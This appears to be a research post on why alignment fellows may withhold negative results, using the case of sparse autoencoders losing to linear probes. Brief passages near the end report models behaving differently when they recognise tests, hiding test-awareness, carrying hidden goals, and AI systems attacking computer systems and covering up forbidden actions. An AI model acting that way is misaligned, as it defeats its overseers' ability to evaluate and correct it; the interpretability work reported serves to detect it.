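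The method matters more to researchers who depend on grants. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024) reported on 31 interviews that MATS had conducted across the field. Funders of independent researchers wanted more proposals in a few established directions and fewer speculative new ones. An independent researcher whose direction is no longer among the established ones may have to change direction or go without funding. Many people do alignment research independently, including 29% of the alumni in MATS's 2024 survey. Funders may have become more flexible since 2024. In January 2026 Kidd praised Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, for recently supporting various new approaches.

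Small organizations can depend just as much on one research direction. Most of them, yams and colleagues found, exist to pursue one founder's idea and mainly want people who can quickly run experiments within it. Someone who already knows the method is useful there from the first week. But if the method fails, the researcher may lose the job, and the founder's reference may be worth less.

Competition for jobs can make even a small loss of value decisive. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates the number of people finishing research fellowships in 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500. According to *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026), eight AI safety organizations were advertising 69 jobs on 17 June that year, and only 6%, or about four, were open to people early in their careers. That count leaves out the largest AI companies and unadvertised jobs, so the real number of openings is higher. But employers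 with this many applicants can set a high bar. If they consider only records worth at least 8, Ana qualifies while SAEs are popular and misses by 0.1 afterwards, although her record has lost less than a fifth of its value.

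## The incentive to withhold a result against one's own method

Suppose a fellow with two SAE papers finds in a new experiment that a linear probe does the same job better. Publishing this would add a paper to their record but make the two earlier ones worth less. Whether they gain overall depends on how much credit the new result earns, how far it lowers the standing of SAEs, and how their mentor reacts.

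### When reporting pays

In the formula *V* = *g* + *qm*, *q* is the probability that readers still value the method. If the new result lowers *q* by *d*, the rest of the record loses *d* · *m*. Let *c* be the credit for the result, after subtracting the effort of writing it up, and let *r* be the cost of losing some of the mentor's goodwill, for example through a weaker reference. Reporting pays if

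*c* > *d* · *m* + *r*

Carla, an invented fellow, has knowledge of SAEs worth *m* = 6. Her result would lower *q* by 0.3, so her earlier papers would lose 1.8, and her mentor doesn't mind either way (*r* = 0). If employers give little credit for negative results (*c* = 1.5), she is 0.3 better off staying silent. If they value a careful comparison at *c* = 3, she gains 1.2 by publishing it.

Carla may not be the only person who can discover the problem. Let *p* be the probability that someone else will soon publish the same failure. Her earlier papers lose value whoever reports it, so silence saves her only (1 − *p*) · *d* · *m* on average, and reporting pays if

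*c* > (1 − *p*) · *d* · *m* + *r*

Even with *c* = 1.5, Carla breaks even when *p* is one in six, and reporting is the better choice at any higher probability. She also has a reason to hurry, since the first person to report a failure usually gets more credit than the second.

The mentor's reaction can matter as much as the credit. Some mentors want to know whether a method works, and a fellow who shows them that it doesn't may get a better reference, which makes *r* negative. A mentor who has built a career on the method may be annoyed instead. Employers rely so much on references that this could hurt the fellow's job prospects more than the paper helps them.

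| Carla's situation | Credit *c* | Loss on earlier papers that silence would avoid | Mentor's reaction *r* | Gain from reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little credit | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0 | −0.3 |
| More credit | 3 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Little credit, others likely to publish (*p* = 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Little credit, mentor pleased | 1.5 | 1.8 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| More credit, mentor annoyed | 3 | 1.8 | 1.5 | −0.3 |

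The damage *d* also depends on who reports the failure. A newcomer's result on one small model may hardly change anyone's mind, in which case Carla loses little by publishing it but probably gains little too. A senior researcher with *m* = 20 would lose 6 at the same *d* but probably has a secure job, whereas a loss of 1.8 could put Carla below the level an employer requires. The inequality doesn't capture this difference because it weights every point of value equally.

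It also leaves out the benefit to other people. If ten fellows are about to spend three months each on the same method, Carla's silence could waste two and a half years of their work without harming her. Many researchers would report the result just to prevent that waste, or because they think withholding it is dishonest.

### Not looking, reframing and not writing up

The easiest way for a researcher to avoid publishing a negative result without hiding a finished one is not to run the decisive baseline. Suppose Carla hasn't yet compared her SAE with a probe and thinks there is an 80% chance that the probe will win. If the SAE wins, her paper gains 0.5. If it loses, she will report that and end up 0.3 worse off, as in the first row of the table. On average, running the test is worth 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.3 = −0.14 to her. A colleague willing to conceal a loss would expect to gain 0.10 from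 the same test, so an honest researcher has a stronger incentive not to run it. Carla can also tell herself that she had no time for the comparison, which may well be true in a twelve-week program.

Another researcher might run the baseline, find that it outperforms the SAE, and write a paper about something else, such as how easy the SAE's features are to interpret. This can be legitimate, since a method that is poor at detecting deception may still be good for exploring a model. It becomes misleading if the paper leaves out the comparison, because readers will assume that nobody has made it or that the SAE did better.

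The result may also never get written up. The fellowship ends, the fellow starts a job, and nobody is paying for the extra month the draft needs.

Psychologists have described similar episodes in their own work. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) collects 13 statements from researchers who had lost confidence in a finding they had published. One of them, Rickard Carlsson, had claimed a new way of measuring mixed stereotypes with the implicit association test, a timed sorting task. He wrote that participants had also taken a third test, which the paper did not mention. Scores on that test correlated highly with scores on the two he reported, which would have undermined the claim that the measure was new.

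Christopher Chabris studied chess masters by showing them positions on one side of their visual field. During peer review, he and his co-author agreed to drop an experiment whose result fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The experiment became a chapter of his doctoral thesis. Several years later he tried to repeat it but couldn't recruit enough chess masters. By then he had also lost some faith in the method, and he left the data unpublished.

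### How many negative results go missing

Withheld results are hard to count directly, so psychologists have compared ordinary papers with *registered reports*, in which a journal reviews the study plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. Researchers using this format have much less reason to hide a failure, and the journal can't reject the paper because of one. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis tested in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

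If the ordinary studies had succeeded only 44% of the time, either of two practices could have raised the published rate to 96%. Researchers could have run about 332 studies, published the 146 that succeeded, and left some 180 negative results unpublished. Or they could have published all 152 studies but made about 79 look positive when they were not, for example by trying several analyses and reporting the one that worked. A mixture of the two is also possible. Both calculations probably overstate the problem, because researchers may choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt. Scheel and colleagues consider it plausible that registered reports suffer less from selective publication and false positives, but their comparison can't separate these causes from differences in the hypotheses.

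Springer Nature's *The state of null results* (2025) reports a much larger survey, with answers from 11,069 researchers in many fields and 166 countries. About 53% had worked on a project that produced mostly or only null results, meaning results that did not support the hypothesis. Of those with null results, 68% had shared them or tried to in some form, including 30% who had submitted a paper to a journal and 6% who had posted a preprint. The percentages are approximate, since the group described as having null results is larger than 53% of the sample. People who care about the subject were probably more likely to answer, so the true rate of sharing may be lower. Springer Nature also publishes journals that accept null results and has an interest in promoting them.

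The survey is one of the few sources that compare career stages. Among researchers with null results, 59% of those early in their careers had shared them or tried to, against 69% in mid-career and 75% of senior researchers. *The state of null results* points out that senior researchers have had more null results to share. That alone could explain the gap, even if newcomers are just as willing to share any given result, or more willing. Suppose each early-career researcher has had one null result and shares any such result with a probability of 0.59. At the same rate, someone with two would have an 83% chance of having shared at least one. Senior researchers would reach 75% with only about one and a half null results each, and many of them must have had more.

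*Challenges in publishing null results in a journal*, a chapter of the same white paper, examines why 1,489 researchers had not shared their null results even though they thought doing so was important. Their most common worry about journal publication was rejection (69%), followed by not knowing where to submit (52%). Fewer expected low citations (35%), reluctant co-authors (25%), a lower opinion among their peers (21%) or harm to their careers (13%).

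People who had published null results reported better experiences than these worries suggest. Of those who had submitted a null result to a journal, 58% had their most recent one accepted. Of the 1,228 whose paper was accepted, 20% said it had helped their career and 6% said it had harmed it. But these 1,228 don't include researchers whose papers were rejected, and researchers who expected serious trouble may never have submitted a null result.

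Some of the individual accounts are closer to Carla's situation because they concern a method and not just a hypothesis. An American physicist showed that a well-known group's method was unreliable in some cases, and reported losing a grant as a result. The paper is now well cited, but the physicist described its effect on their career as entirely negative. A materials scientist published data showing that false positives were sustaining one line of research on removing sulfur from coal. Work in that area nearly stopped, so few later papers could cite the result, but publishing it improved the scientist's reputation for care. Citations may greatly understate the credit due to a negative result that persuades everyone to abandon a method.

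After one journal rejected a paper, a medical researcher in Denmark spent two years submitting it to 11 more. The team had to make it sound less negative to get it published.

### Admitting that one's own finding was wrong

Carla's result counts against her own published work, so research on scientists who doubt their earlier findings is closer to her case than research on null results in new projects, which may not count against anything their authors have published. Besides collecting statements, Rohrer and colleagues ran an anonymous survey that 316 scientists completed, many of them psychologists. About 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their findings. Asked about the case for which they felt most responsible, only 17% of this group said their doubts were on the public record, usually somewhere other than with the original article.

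The most common reason respondents gave for staying silent was that they weren't sure enough (68%). Nearly half thought disclosure was unnecessary because the finding had attracted little attention. A third worried about hurting their co-authors' feelings, and 24% worried about how others would see their loss of confidence. The sample was not representative. It ranged from graduate students to tenured professors, but the published results aren't broken down by career stage.

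The 13 signed statements suggest that a little credit may not be enough. Rohrer and colleagues offered contributors a publication for describing what had gone wrong, and the project's website had about 4,700 page views. About 12% of the survey respondents, about 38 people, had a case that met the project's conditions, so many more researchers elsewhere must have had one too. In terms of the model, the organizers raised *c*, and most eligible people still did not come forward, though some presumably never heard of the project.

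Scientists may overestimate how much admitting an error would hurt their reputations. Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, asked 281 published scientists to imagine that another laboratory had failed to reproduce a finding. Half imagined that the finding was their own and predicted how other scientists would judge them. The rest imagined that it was someone else's and said how they would judge that person. In each group, about half read that the original scientist then admitted being wrong, and the others read that the scientist continued to defend the finding.

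On a scale from 1 to 5, where higher numbers mean a worse reputation, participants expected a score of 2.87 for themselves but gave other scientists 2.24. They judged other scientists who admitted the error less harshly (2.09) than those who defended the finding (2.38), but expected an admission to make almost no difference to their own reputations.

This is encouraging for Carla, but the experiment doesn't quite cover her choice. Everyone in the scenarios already knew about the failed replication, so the original scientist could only accept it or dispute it. Carla could say nothing, and perhaps nobody would know. The experiment also relied on imagined situations, and people may be less forgiving than they expect when they choose whom to hire. The average participant had 23 publications, and Fetterman and Sassenberg left open whether a failed replication could prevent a junior scientist from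 getting a job.

Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, surveyed 4,786 American adults, 428 undergraduates and 313 researchers, and found that they judged scientists more on how they pursued knowledge and responded to new evidence than on whether their first result was true. However, *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* (2022) argues that scientists' fears about failed replications may be partly justified, because someone who admits a mistake may look better than someone who denies it but still worse than someone whose mistake never came to light.

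### Retractions and junior authors

The clearest evidence that a failed paper hurts newcomers more than senior researchers comes from retractions. *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers* (Memon, Makovi and AlShebli, 2023) covers 4,578 papers retracted between 1990 and 2015 and their 14,579 authors. Of the authors who stopped publishing, 45.9% did so in the year of the retraction or the year before. Authors whose retraction came within three years of their first publication were much more likely to stop publishing around the time of the retraction.

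Retractions may not explain all of this pattern. Many students publish one paper and then leave research. If a journal retracts that paper within a year, they count as leaving around the time of the retraction even if it didn't influence them. To account for such cases, Memon and colleagues matched 2,743 of the authors with others who had no retraction but were in the same discipline and had similar records up to the year the retracted paper came out. The authors with a retraction still left publishing earlier, and the gap was larger when the retraction had attracted more attention. Those who kept publishing retained and gained more collaborators than their matches.

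An eminent co-author doesn't necessarily protect a junior one. *The reverse Matthew effect* (Jin, Jones and colleagues, 2019) found that after a retraction, citations to eminent authors' earlier work hardly fell, while citations to their less eminent co-authors' earlier work dropped substantially. The Matthew effect is the tendency of famous researchers to get most of the credit for joint successes. A likely explanation for the reverse effect is that readers who can't tell who made the error blame the newcomer, who lacks the long record that suggests a well-known mentor is competent.

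But a retraction is a much stronger signal than a negative result about a method. It usually means that a paper is unreliable, and more than half of the retractions that Memon and colleagues examined involved misconduct or plagiarism. Authors in those cases were more likely to leave at the time of the retraction than authors who had made a mistake. If Carla shows that probes beat SAEs, her earlier papers on training SAEs may still be entirely correct. They are less useful than she had hoped, but nobody has a reason to doubt her honesty, so she would probably suffer much less than an author with a retraction.

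### What carries over to alignment research

Several of the main obstacles to publishing negative results in other sciences are weaker in alignment research. Much of the work first appears as preprints and forum posts, so a fellow doesn't need a journal's approval. The two most common worries in Springer Nature's chapter on obstacles, rejection and not knowing where to submit, largely disappear. Worries about citations, co-authors and peers remain. A forum post may also earn less credit than a conference paper when the fellow applies for jobs, so easier publication can lower *c* as well as the effort required.

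A failed comparison in alignment research also tends to show that another method works better. A psychologist who finds no effect may have little else to report, but Carla can present her result as evidence that probes work well. This makes the paper useful to people who never cared about SAEs, and running the comparison gives her some experience with the better method.

Uncertainty kept most of Rohrer and colleagues' respondents silent, and it is likely to be worse for a fellow. After twelve weeks with an unfamiliar technique, a fellow may not know whether the method failed or they trained it badly. An experienced mentor can help them tell the difference, but a mentor who believes in the method may suggest another adjustment each time it fails. The fellowship could then end before the fellow has either a positive result or a convincing negative one.

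Relations with co-authors may also matter more. A third of those silent respondents worried about hurting their co-authors' feelings, and a fellow's most important co-author is usually the mentor whose reference they need. The field is also small, so someone who criticizes a method may later apply for a job or grant controlled by a person who helped develop it. The physicist's story of losing a grant is only one person's account, but something similar could easily happen in alignment research.

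These studies show that negative results often go unreported and that newcomers can suffer badly when a paper fails. None of them recorded how much of a researcher's other work depended on the finding in question, so they don't show whether people with a one-method record are more likely to stay silent, and that part of the argument still depends on the model.

Under this model, fellows have more reason to withhold failures of methods that few people use. When many teams use a popular method and share their code and models, someone else will probably find its weaknesses soon, so a fellow has little to gain by waiting. With a method that only one mentor and a few fellows use, *p* may be close to zero, and the mentor is more likely to have a personal stake in it. Publicly known failures will therefore tend to involve popular methods, even if obscure ones fail just as often.

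## Sparse autoencoders, who reported the failures and what followed

In 2023 and 2024 the sparse autoencoder (SAE) was one of the most popular methods in mechanistic interpretability. From early 2025 several teams published evidence that SAEs performed worse than simpler techniques, or that the usual measures of SAE quality were unreliable. Most of these teams had worked on SAEs themselves, so the episode shows how some researchers responded to disappointing results from a method they had put work into.

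### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called an *activation vector*, which it updates at every layer. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because each may respond to several unrelated concepts. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, this happens because the model represents more concepts than the vector has numbers, by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activation vectors. The directions interfere little as long as only a few concepts are active at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find these directions.

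The first part of an SAE, the encoder, converts an activation vector *x* of *n* numbers into a much longer list, *z*₁ to *z*ₘ, in which nearly every entry is zero. The second part, the decoder, tries to rebuild *x* from the few entries that are not:

*x̂* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ + *b*

Each *d* is the direction of one feature, the matching *z* is how strongly that feature is active, and *b* is a constant. In their main experiments, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used *n* = 2,304 and *m* = 73,728, with between 80 and 320 features active at a time. The standard version of an SAE learns its encoder and decoder by minimizing the average of this loss over many activation vectors:

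Loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* · (|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + … + |*z*ₘ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the features. The number *λ* sets the balance between them. Suppose an SAE can describe a vector either with many features (total activity 30, error 2) or with few (total activity 10, error 3). At *λ* = 0.1 the losses are 5 and 4, so training favors using few features. At *λ* = 0.01 they are 2.3 and 3.1, so it favors using many.

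The loss doesn't require a feature to mean anything to a person. Researchers hope that the shortest accurate description will use the same concepts as the model, and they check for this afterwards by reading the texts that activate each feature most. But nobody has a list of a real model's true concepts to compare the features with, which made SAEs hard to evaluate.

### Why SAEs suited first papers

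In 2023, two groups, one of them at Anthropic, showed that SAEs could find interpretable features in small language models, such as one for DNA sequences and one for legal terms. Other researchers soon trained SAEs on much larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) lists later work that lowered reconstruction error, made training more efficient, found flaws and proposed repairs, used SAEs to study how models represent things, released large collections of trained SAEs and built benchmarks for them. A newcomer could find a project in any of these areas.

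The experiments were also cheap. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their SAEs in about 12 hours on a single high-end graphics chip, using an open-source library. If an hour on that chip costs $3, training one SAE costs $36, and a fellow with MATS's maximum computing budget of $16,000 a month could train more than 400 a month. Many projects needed no training because Google DeepMind had released Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for its open Gemma models.

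Researchers could also try many SAE variants. A TopK SAE replaces the sparsity penalty with a rule that keeps only the *k* most active features. BatchTopK applies a similar rule across a batch of examples, JumpReLU adjusts the threshold at which each feature switches on, and Matryoshka SAEs arrange features in a hierarchy. A fellow could design another variant, show that it had lower error at the same sparsity, and write it up within a twelve-week program.

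It was less clear what a lower error meant. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his DeepMind team, Nanda (2025) called the team's early metrics "pretty mediocre", but they gave the researchers a number to improve. A newcomer could therefore produce a publishable result without knowing whether SAEs were useful for anything else.

### Comparisons with linear probes

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts to a chatbot. The usual tool is a linear probe trained on the full activation vector. Such a probe might rely on accidental patterns in its training data and fail on new kinds of prompt. The team expected a probe restricted to a few SAE features to use only the relevant concepts, and so to work better on unfamiliar prompts.

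The training data combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. Some harmful requests included a *jailbreak*, wording meant to get a model to do something it would normally refuse. The team also turned some of the requests into harmless tasks, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The hardest test was out-of-distribution, meaning it used different datasets, jailbreaks and harmless tasks. The team used 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the out-of-distribution test.

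The ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, the SAE probe did well on prompts like those in its training data but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team then trained the SAEs further on chat data, which closed only about half the gap.

SAEs did help Smith and colleagues notice accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as whether a prompt ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before the comparison. Removing them may have favored the linear probe, which could otherwise have learned to rely on them. The team thought they could probably have found the differences without SAEs, given more time.

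Kantamneni and colleagues had published a broader test a month earlier. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines. For each task, they picked whichever of five ordinary techniques did best on validation data and applied it to fresh test data. They then measured whether adding SAE probes to the choices improved the result. This design avoids the common mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting the one that happened to do best on the test data.

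With plenty of training data, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have fallen slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder in ways they thought would favor SAEs. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, or mislabeled up to half of the examples. SAE probes did not improve average performance in any of these conditions. In eight further tasks, the test prompts differed from the training prompts, for example in language, and SAE probes often did worse than a simple baseline.

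The team also checked some other proposed uses of SAEs, such as finding mislabeled data and accidental correlations. SAEs looked promising at first, but simple baselines achieved similar results. Nguyen and colleagues later found that SAEs seemed better at recognizing personal information, though not when all the text was in English. DeepMind's team acknowledged this exception.

### Whether the fault lay with SAEs

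Smith and colleagues themselves raised an interpretation of the DeepMind result that is more favorable to SAEs. The model may represent weapons, secrecy, anger and many other things that together suggest harm, rather than a single concept of harmful intent. A perfect SAE would then list these separately, and no small selection of them would match the label. The linear probe would do better because it can add up hundreds of weak clues.

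If that is right, the test shows a limit of interpretability more than a defect in SAEs. A model may not use the categories that matter to safety researchers. In that case, any method that describes the model in its own concepts would have the same problem.

Another of the team's results counts against this explanation. Smith and colleagues trained ordinary linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction, *x̂*. If the SAE had merely split harmful intent into parts, these probes should have done as well as the original probe, because they could combine any number of features. They did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts, so the SAE had also lost relevant information. A defender could answer that the missing information never consisted of separate concepts, but then no SAE could have captured it.

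The objection is stronger against the results for one or 20 features, where both explanations are possible. But it doesn't affect the choice of tool for detecting harmful prompts, since the linear probe was more accurate and took less compute, whatever the reason.

### Comparisons with random numbers

Two university-based teams tested the measures researchers had used to show that SAEs worked. The first team's paper, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025), compared SAEs for trained language models with SAEs for models whose internal weights were random. A random model has learned nothing, so its SAE should score much lower on a good measure.

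The researchers used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They randomized the weights in several ways and trained SAEs on each version. A language model explained what activated each feature in a sample of 100 from each SAE. It then judged, from the explanation alone, whether the words marked in a text were the ones where the feature was active. A high score meant that the explanation fitted the feature.

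In many settings, especially with the larger models, SAEs for random models scored about as well as SAEs for trained ones. As a control, the researchers replaced a trained model's usual representation of each word with random noise, and the score dropped to about chance. A random model still passes along some information about which word it was given, so an SAE can find features for particular words, and these are easy to explain.

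In trained models, however, features from later layers were less tied to single words, which suggests that they represented more abstract concepts, while the features of random models stayed simple in every layer. Heap and colleagues concluded that a high score doesn't prove that an SAE has found something the model learned, and they recommended routine comparisons with random models. This is mainly a criticism of the measure, since an SAE can find real concepts even if the score doesn't show it.

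Korznikov and colleagues had no list of true concepts to check SAEs against, so they made their own data. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each artificial activation vector by adding about 20 of them together with varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of SAE on these vectors, each with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time, and checked how many of the original directions each SAE had found.

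In the more realistic version of the test, some directions appeared far more often than others. All four SAEs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, which would normally count as a good result. But the JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, fewer than 300 of the 3,200, while TopK recovered 43%. Most of the directions the SAEs found were the common ones.

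When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK came close to only three of the 3,200. So SAEs can succeed at this task in easy conditions, but the result can depend heavily on the variant. The test also assumes the superposition hypothesis, which holds that models store concepts as sparse combinations of directions. If real models don't, the results may have little bearing on them.

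The team also trained SAEs on real language models while keeping parts of them at or near random starting values. These scores are for fully trained SAEs and the partly random versions:

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classification with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted changes to a model's knowledge | 0.72 | 0.73 |

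"Partly random" covers three versions. The least restrictive allowed a good deal of learning, because each direction could turn by up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given concept, but after such a turn it can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the concept. A good score for that version therefore doesn't show that random directions are as useful as learned ones. The results do support the paper's more modest conclusion that these measures cannot establish that an SAE's features are meaningful.

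### Who the authors were

All four teams included people with earlier SAE work:

| Study | Authors' institutions | Earlier SAE work by some of the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Heap and colleagues, January 2025 | University of Bristol | SAEs covering several layers at once; SAEs with a different training objective |
| Kantamneni and colleagues, February 2025 | MIT and Google DeepMind | Studies of how models represent things; the JumpReLU variant |
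| Smith and colleagues, March 2025 | Google DeepMind | JumpReLU; Gemma Scope |
| Korznikov and colleagues, February 2026 | HSE University in Russia and other institutes | A new SAE variant |

Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who had led the work on JumpReLU, and Neel Nanda co-wrote both comparisons with linear probes, so the decisions to publish them were not fully independent, although the experiments were separate. DeepMind's tests also used SAEs that the team had built, and Smith and colleagues wrote that they had put a lot of energy into the method.

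Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels, who shared first authorship while at MIT, have the careers most relevant to a newcomer. Engels had already published papers that used SAEs, the method he was now criticizing. Both had the backing of experienced co-authors who were willing to put their names to a negative result, including the MIT professor Max Tegmark and Nanda, who also mentors fellows at MATS.

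Less than a year later, Engels co-wrote *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* with Smith and Nanda, in which DeepMind's team announced its change of direction. By May 2026 Kantamneni was at Anthropic and shared first authorship of *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). The paper introduced a method in which one language model describes an activation vector in words and another tries to rebuild the vector from the description. The team used it to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

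Kantamneni had changed methods but was still working on making a model's internal activity understandable. The new method resembles an SAE, since both convert an activation vector into a more readable form and are trained to reconstruct the original from it. A year spent finding out where SAEs failed was probably useful experience for designing an alternative.

Both researchers stayed at the front of the field after publishing a negative result. It is harder to say whether publishing it helped them, because they also had strong technical skills and well-known co-authors. The Bristol team's paper did well by the usual academic standard. Heap and colleagues published it at ICLR 2026, one of the main machine learning conferences.

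### Whether dependence delayed the results

Researchers could have run these comparisons sooner. Linear probes had existed since at least 2016, and plenty of trained SAEs were available to test by 2024. DeepMind's team spent most of that year on SAEs. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith, Nanda and their co-authors admitted to "significant tactical errors" and said they would have progressed much faster by testing SAEs on practical tasks instead of measuring reconstruction and sparsity. Nanda said he hadn't learned much in the first half of 2024.

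The team blamed its choice of measures for this. That may well be the whole explanation, since it was reasonable to spend some time improving a new method before judging it. Smith and colleagues also pointed out that it is hard to tell a fundamental flaw from one that the next variant might fix. Some people did test SAEs on practical tasks in 2024, and a few encouraging results gave researchers who saw them reason to continue.

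But dependence on SAEs could have caused the same delay. Someone whose next paper reports a lower reconstruction error has little reason to ask whether reconstruction error matters. We can't tell from Nanda's account whether the cause was this or an honest mistake, and the people involved may not be able to tell either.

Insiders were among the first to publish the comparisons. Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies in which SAEs had failed to help with a practical task, both from 2024. One found that a model's ordinary neurons separated geographic information better than SAE features did. The other found that SAEs were less effective than existing techniques at removing knowledge about biological weapons. The Bristol, MIT and DeepMind results followed within three months of one another in early 2025.

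It was harder for supporters of SAEs to dismiss negative results from insiders. An outsider who finds that an SAE performs badly may have trained it badly. DeepMind's team tried several ways of adapting its SAEs to chat data before concluding that they were worse than linear probes. Because the team had built some of the best SAEs available, its failure to make them work was more convincing.

The conditions for reporting were also unusually good under the inequality *c* > (1 − *p*) · *d* · *m* + *r*. SAEs were famous enough for a careful negative result to attract attention, so the credit *c* was high. Several groups were testing them at the same time, which raised *p*, the chance that someone else would publish the failure. Nanda was a co-author, so Kantamneni and Engels had no reason to fear annoying him, and *r* was low.

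Even the damage from each paper (*d*) was probably small. Smith and colleagues wrote that their own results were disheartening but would not have been enough to make them change direction. They changed direction because of several negative results combined, including other teams' work on steering models and removing knowledge from them. When many papers together discredit a method, each author is responsible for only a little of the loss to their own earlier work.

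So the model predicts that people in this position would report the failures, and they did. The case is much weaker evidence of what a fellow would do if their mentor believed in an obscure method that nobody else was testing. It also doesn't show how common silence was among SAE researchers, because we can't see negative results that went unpublished. The four teams may be most of those who found serious problems, or 40 others may have found them earlier and moved on. The scarcity of negative results before 2025 could mean that few people looked for problems or that many looked and kept quiet.

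DeepMind's post contains a hint that some results of this kind go unpublished. Smith and colleagues published their findings as a collection of short pieces because they didn't think the work would make a good paper. Salaried researchers lose little by doing that, but a fellow who needs a paper by the end of the program might have put the same results aside and started something else.

### The change of direction at DeepMind and Anthropic

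DeepMind's team acted on the results at once, making basic research on SAEs a lower priority in March 2025 and turning to other subjects, such as comparing two versions of a model and studying models trained to deceive. It suggested that SAE researchers spend less effort on small gains in reconstruction and sparsity and more on understanding the method's flaws, but did not tell them to stop. Smith and colleagues saw Matryoshka SAEs as a hopeful sign because this variant had reduced one known flaw, but it was among those that did badly in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test the following year.

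The larger change came in December 2025, when the team gave up the goal of fully reverse-engineering neural networks in favor of pragmatic interpretability. One of its main examples was an Anthropic study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown no misaligned behavior in Anthropic's tests, partly because it could tell they were tests. Anthropic's researchers calculated the difference between the activations produced by two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real conversation. When they subtracted this difference from the model's activations, misaligned behavior appeared about 8% of the time. SAEs did no better than this simple technique, although researchers had hoped they would find cleaner directions for this purpose.

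The team still recommended SAEs for what it called unsupervised discovery, meaning finding things in a model that nobody had thought to look for. For instance, researchers had used them to extract a hidden goal from a model and to find that models represent whether they know facts about a particular person or thing. The team argued that once a researcher knows what to look for, it is better to collect examples of it and train a probe. DeepMind also continued to provide tools for others, and announced Gemma Scope 2 three weeks later.

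Anthropic's interpretability team announced a comparable change later and for different reasons, some of which had little to do with how SAEs had performed in tests. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that priorities had shifted over the past year. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needed people who could work out why. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which is a natural question for interpretability researchers whichever method they use.

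In August 2026, members of the same team were still working toward the older goal. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) started from the hope of reading a neural network like a computer program. They broke a one-layer model into connections between features and other components, and examined which connections affected its behavior.

### Where SAE work continued

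More than a year after DeepMind's negative results, newcomers at Anthropic were still developing SAEs. The June 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes SAEs as a valuable tool for studying safety problems and presents an Anthropic Fellows Program project by Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson. An ordinary SAE produces a separate set of active features for every word or part of a word, so a short conversation can produce thousands of active features. Der, Kamath and Thompson instead averaged the activation vectors over each turn in a conversation and trained an SAE on the averages.

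In one example, a chatbot gave the wrong answer to a number puzzle. The most active features of an ordinary SAE concerned numbers and arithmetic, while the new version's most active feature concerned wrong answers to puzzles. The researchers also showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 the features from one turn and asked it to pick that turn out of ten. It chose correctly 74% of the time with the new version's features and 95% with those of an ordinary SAE, which often reveal particular words. But when asked which features described the turn more completely, Claude preferred the new version's 77% of the time.

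These figures compare one kind of SAE with another. They don't show whether either is better than a simpler approach, such as asking a language model to summarize the conversation. Still, the project fits what DeepMind's team thought SAEs were good for, since it is meant to help people notice unexpected behavior.

Academic work also continued. In the same month, the Kempner Institute's *Kempner Research Round Up* (2026) listed a new theory by William Dorrell, a research fellow at the Harvard institute, that explains several odd behaviors of SAEs, including the tendency of a broad feature to split into narrower ones. Neuronpedia (2026), a public website for exploring the insides of language models, announced more SAEs in both May and June.

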